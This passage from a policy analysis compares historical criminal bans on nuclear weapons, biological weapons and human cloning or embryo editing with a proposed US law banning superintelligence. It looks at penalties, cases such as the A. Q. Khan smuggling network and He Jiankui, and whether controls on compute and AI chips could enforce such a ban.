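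### Lessons for catastrophic risks

Most of the conditions that make these offences enforceable are missing when the danger is a pathogen or an AI system out of control. A woman who finds a fake sexual image of herself can show it to police and often name a suspect. Planning a biological attack with a chatbot has no victim until the attack happens, so police would need a tip from the AI company, an informer or a supplier of materials.

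Cutting the share of Grok's images that sexualise real people from 3 per cent to 1 per cent would spare a great many people. As with stolen models, a partial reduction offers far less protection against a catastrophe, and a 48-hour removal rule would be too slow for weapon-making instructions.

The evidence from X about who notices misuse is more useful. X's reports led to some arrests because it held the requests, the account details and the images. Companies that run chatbots hold the same kind of records about people who ask for help with weapons. A duty to report credible cases to the police would make use of those records, but it would also expose private conversations and could drive the most careful offenders to downloadable models, which leave no records with any company.

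## Criminal bans on nuclear, biological and genetic work as precedents

Legislatures criminalized catastrophic weapons and some genetic experiments long before anyone proposed doing the same for AI. Senator Bernie Sanders's office appeals to this history when it calls the 20-year maximum penalty in the superintelligence bill "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons".

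### The nuclear penalties

The nuclear penalties are much heavier. OpenJurist's *42 USC 2122* reproduces the section of the Atomic Energy Act that forbids anyone, inside or outside the United States, to knowingly take part in developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon. Under the penalty clause in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, an offender faces 25 years to life in prison. That minimum is five years longer than the maximum sentence for building superintelligence, and it rises to 30 years for using the weapon. A life sentence is mandatory if anyone dies.

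Congress added that clause in December 2004. Before then, the maximum sentence was ten years, or life for someone who intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

The sponsors' comparison works better for some related offences. Knowingly supporting the nuclear weapons programme of a "foreign terrorist power" carries up to 20 years in prison, according to OpenJurist's *18 USC 832*. Building a reactor or dealing in plutonium without a licence carries up to ten years. This is the closest nuclear counterpart to breaching the AI bill's pause, because the law punishes unauthorised work even if nobody has made a weapon. The bill would set a penalty of up to twice that ten-year maximum and would also punish recklessness, whereas these nuclear offences require a person to act knowingly or wilfully.

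American prosecutors have rarely needed the heaviest penalties. In 2010 they accused a former Los Alamos physicist, Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, of conspiring to help Venezuela develop an atomic weapon. His supposed Venezuelan contact was an undercover FBI agent. Mascheroni pleaded guilty to lesser charges and was sentenced to five years in prison.

### Uranium, inspectors and the Khan network

Most efforts to prevent nuclear weapons happen before any prosecutor is involved. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one. To enrich that much, a country normally needs thousands of centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed. Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty must let IAEA inspectors measure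 their nuclear material and monitor it with cameras and seals. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had hidden an enrichment programme, and the agency drew up an Additional Protocol that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites in countries that accept it.

The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan showed how a smuggler could get round these controls. He had worked for a Dutch firm with access to centrifuge designs, and returned to Pakistan in 1975. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict two years later because he had not properly received the summons. His network later supplied Libya, Iran and North Korea. In *Nuclear Black Markets*, Albright, a physicist who has studied the network for decades, told Congress in 2007 that Khan had outwitted Western agencies for most of a smuggling career of more than 30 years.

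According to Albright and Rietz's *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, the network involved more than 50 key people. The table gives the outcomes for the best-known members. The Tinner sons' sentences come from Swissinfo's *Tinner family avoids jail*, and the Dutch supplier's from Stop Wapenhandel's *Sentence for key AQ Khan middleman marks decades of failed Dutch export* (2009).

| Person | Part in the network | Outcome |
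|---|---|---|
| A. Q. Khan | Ran it from Pakistan | Confessed in 2004; pardon and several years of house arrest |
| B. S. A. Tahir | Khan's main middleman | No charge; four years' detention in Malaysia |
| Gotthard Lerch | Supplied pipework for Libya's enrichment plant | Five and a half years, of which he served about two |
| Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges | Worked on that plant in South Africa | Terms of up to 18 years, converted mostly to house arrest |
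| Friedrich Tinner | Made centrifuge parts | Two years, suspended |
| Urs and Marco Tinner | Made centrifuge parts | 50 and 41 months, already served before the verdict |
| Henk Slebos | Exported to Pakistan from the Netherlands | 18 months, six of them suspended; €135,000 in fines |

Most other members of the network never faced a court. The Swiss judges found that the Tinners had received 25.6 million Swiss francs, a small part of it from the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which recruited the family in 2003. The three men spent about eight years in custody between them, so they received roughly 3.2 million francs, before costs, for each year of custody. That makes it hard to agree with Albright and Rietz, who attended the trial, that the convictions send a strong message of deterrence. They also thought that most members of the network had escaped adequate punishment.

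The problem was evidence, not the maximum sentences. Germany's war weapons law allowed 15 years, but the government could not prove that Lerch knew he was helping Libya build a bomb, according to Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate*. In the Tinner case, the Swiss government secretly destroyed about 900,000 files, partly to hide the family's work for the CIA. Prosecutors could rebuild the case only because copies had survived, some held by other governments and the IAEA. An AI laboratory that does secret work for its own government might be similarly protected from prosecution.

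Gaps in the definitions also helped the smugglers. Wagner (2025), in *3 Lessons From Switzerland's Weak Punishment of Nuclear Smugglers*, describes how Swiss officials let the company VAT export parts for uranium enrichment because the rules banned only complete centrifuges. The superintelligence bill's list of precursor traits would avoid that gap but make the offence vaguer.

Nuclear smuggling to Libya ended after American and British intelligence had a ship carrying centrifuge parts diverted to an Italian port in October 2003. The following April, the UN Security Council required every state to outlaw the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to private groups and to control exports. By 2021, only 76 countries had adequate export control laws, according to an index cited in The Dispatch (2021). Many governments evidently passed no effective law even though the Security Council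 required it.

### Biological weapons and a treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, requires its members to ban biological weapons at home. Britain made developing them punishable by life imprisonment in 1974, and the United States did the same in 1990. The treaty defines the weapons by purpose, so members may keep microbes and toxins of types and in quantities that suit vaccines, protection or other peaceful uses. The treaty has no inspectors, and negotiations to add them collapsed in 2001 when the United States withdrew its support.

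The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents, yet it broke the treaty almost at once. It expanded its weapons programme under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. No court tried anyone for it. A state is unlikely to prosecute its own scientists for crimes it ordered, and no foreign police force could enter the laboratories.

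National criminal laws have been more useful against individuals, mostly careless ones. In 2014 American courts sentenced James Everett Dutschke to 25 years in prison and Shannon Richardson to 18 for sending letters containing ricin, a poison from castor beans, to President Barack Obama and others. The anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 were much harder to trace. The FBI eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who handled anthrax lawfully for vaccine research, but he killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him.

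In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial collection. Owning them was not a federal crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over the order. Congress then filled a gap in the control of supplies by requiring laboratories to register before shipping or receiving the most dangerous microbes. This gives police a record to check, but someone who can isolate a pathogen from nature doesn't need a supplier.

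### Cloned and edited embryos

Britain passed an emergency ban on human cloning in December 2001, weeks after a High Court judge ruled that its embryo law did not cover cloned embryos. Anyone who placed a cloned embryo in a woman's womb faced up to ten years in prison, and nobody is known to have broken the ban. Higher courts later reversed the ruling, which meant the existing law had already covered cloning, though with lighter penalties.

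China had no specific offence of creating gene-edited babies when the biophysicist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that he had done so. Its 2003 ethics guidelines carried no penalties, and its rules on assisted reproduction capped fines for medical institutions at 30,000 yuan (Library of Congress, 2018). In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted him of illegal medical practice, an existing crime that covers people who treat patients without a doctor's qualification. According to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019), his team had forged an ethics certificate and recruited eight couples, and three edited babies were born. He received three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, a hundred times the maximum under the rules on assisted reproduction.

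The old offence of illegal medical practice covered He Jiankui because he was not a doctor. A qualified fertility specialist who had done the same might have escaped it, so a new crime could fill that gap. The verdict also left the law unclear. Lei and Qiu (2020) complained in *He Jiankui's Crime is More than Illegal Medical Practice* that the court had published no reasoning and that the wording reported in the press allowed several interpretations.

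Since 1 March 2021, China has made it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. The maximum sentence is seven years, according to China Daily. Implantation is a clear line because it is a physical act that either happened or did not. But if a scientist edits sperm and then fertilises an egg with it, a court would still have to decide whether the embryo counts as edited. Tian (2024), in *Research on Difficult Problems of Crime of Illegally Implanting Gene-edited and Cloned*, argues that the offence should exclude basic and preclinical experiments that endanger neither human genetic safety nor ethics.

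Other scholars are less satisfied. Li (2026), in *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology*, thinks the wording already lags behind the technology. Li also says that evidence is hard to collect because the experiments are specialised, and that several departments share the oversight. Ye, in *On the Legal Interest of Illegally Implanting Gene-Edited or Cloned Embryos*, finds it hard even to identify the interest the crime protects, partly because there had been no case in any other country.

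Chinese scientists quoted in Scientific American's *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research* expected the punishments to deter others. Research has continued short of pregnancy. In June 2026, American scientists reported that they had edited embryos not meant for pregnancies (Dattaro, 2026, *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*). No further births of edited children are known, but the authorities learned of He Jiankui's experiment because he boasted about it. A scientist who wanted healthy edited children more than fame could keep quiet, and the children would look like any others.

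### Bans that might have held without a law

The absence of a banned activity does not prove that the law prevented it. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, partly for reasons other than scientists' fear of prison. American alliances gave some countries a reason not to build a bomb, and the cost put off others. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes largely under American pressure.

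The United States, which never passed a federal ban on human reproductive cloning, is a rough comparison for Britain, which made it a crime. No credible report of a cloned baby has come from the United States. Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 reconstructed eggs, and few doctors would run that risk with women and children, so the British law may have prevented nothing.

Secret breaches bias the comparison the other way, because they make a ban look more successful than it is. In 1978 a researcher could reasonably have cited the biological weapons treaty as a successful ban, because the anthrax leak was still a year away. Today's verdict on embryo editing could be wrong for the same reason. The selection of cases is also a problem, since these three bans are famous and concern spectacular harms. A study that started from narcotics or alcohol would reach much more pessimistic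 conclusions about prohibition. Three cases that differ in many ways cannot show which feature made a ban work, so the scores below are judgements about how difficult enforcement would be and should not be added together.

### A superintelligence ban on the same five points

| Point | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Cloning and embryo editing | Superintelligence ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
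| Clear definition | Strong for bombs, weaker for parts | Partial: depends on purpose | Strong: implantation | Weak; strong for the temporary pause |
| Scarce inputs | Strong: enriched uranium, plutonium | Weak: microbes multiply | Partial: eggs, clinics, willing parents | Strong for now: advanced chips |
| Detectability | Partial: plants are large, but Khan lasted decades | Weak | Partial: only if someone talks | Partial: large data centres are visible, abilities are not |
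| Agreement among states | Strong: nearly universal treaty with inspectors | Partial: nearly universal treaty without them | Weak: no worldwide binding treaty | Weak: no treaty |
| Support in the profession | Partial: many physicists worked on bombs | Partial: broad rejection, but a huge Soviet workforce | Strong | Divided |

The ban on cloning seems to have held despite weak international agreement, probably because so few people wanted to break it. The five points don't measure how much people want to break a ban. Cloning a child brings no military advantage and little money. The United States already had nuclear weapons when President Richard Nixon gave up biological ones in 1969, so it had less reason to keep them. Superintelligence could bring its owner enormous wealth and power, so a ban on it would need to be stronger on all five points than the cloning laws are.

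The profession's support matters because colleagues are often the first to know. Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui within days. Khan's profession did not restrain him, since Pakistan treated him as a national hero. AI researchers disagree about what they are building. Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, one of the bill's supporters, considers an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present path, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). His employer is among the companies competing to build the most capable systems.

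### Computing power as the uranium of AI

The best precedent for supporters of a ban is the control of materials. The most capable models need huge numbers of advanced chips. A few companies design these chips, and one Taiwanese company manufactures most of them. A rough calculation shows how visible a training run would be. The Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2023, performs about 10^15 operations a second at a precision often used in training, and large runs may achieve 40 per cent of that. A run of 10^25 operations, the threshold for the bill's pause, would then take about 290,000 chip-days, or 3,200 chips working for three months. With servers and cooling, the chips would use about 4.5 megawatts, as much electricity as a few thousand homes.

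A run a hundred times larger would need 320,000 of these chips for the same three months and about 450 megawatts of power, nearly half the output of a large nuclear reactor. A company could not hide that from its electricity supplier or from satellites. The smaller run could go unnoticed in an ordinary data centre, so a regulator would need records from chip sellers and cloud companies to find it.

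Sanders has also tried to restrict the input itself, with a March 2026 bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes safety laws (U.S. Senate, 2026). Existing data centres would keep running. According to its summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill would also have the Energy Department collect and publish data on AI data centres, which could help inspectors as well as voters.

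But chips are harder to supervise than uranium. Enriching uranium to weapons grade has few peaceful purposes, while the chips used to train AI models can also answer customers' questions and forecast the weather. An inspector who sees a busy data centre therefore still has to find out what it is being used for. Chips are also small enough to smuggle, and American prosecutors have brought cases over Nvidia chips diverted to China.

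The control weakens further as training methods and chips become more efficient. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10^27 operations today will take fewer than 10^25 in under seven years. More efficient chips would also shrink the data centre. The legislature could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would bring in more universities and small companies, and inspectors would no longer have only a few sites to watch.

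Chip controls offer less protection against theft. Khan took knowledge of centrifuges home to Pakistan, which still needed years of work, uranium and special parts from foreign suppliers before it had a bomb. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product, which fits on a few disks and runs on a tiny fraction of the chips that trained it. Anyone can download an openly published model and train it further with far less computation than the original run. Chip controls remain useful against the first system that surpasses all earlier ones, because even a thief would probably need a large data centre to build something better than the stolen model.

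US nuclear law has a separate offence for passing on secret weapons data, which applies even to people who hold the data lawfully. Offenders face up to ten years in prison if they have reason to believe that the recipient will use it to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and up to life if they intend this. Congress could create a similar offence for sharing the weights of the most dangerous AI models. Unlike theft laws, it would cover an owner who handed them over. But such an offence works only while the information is secret. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had printed much the same information.
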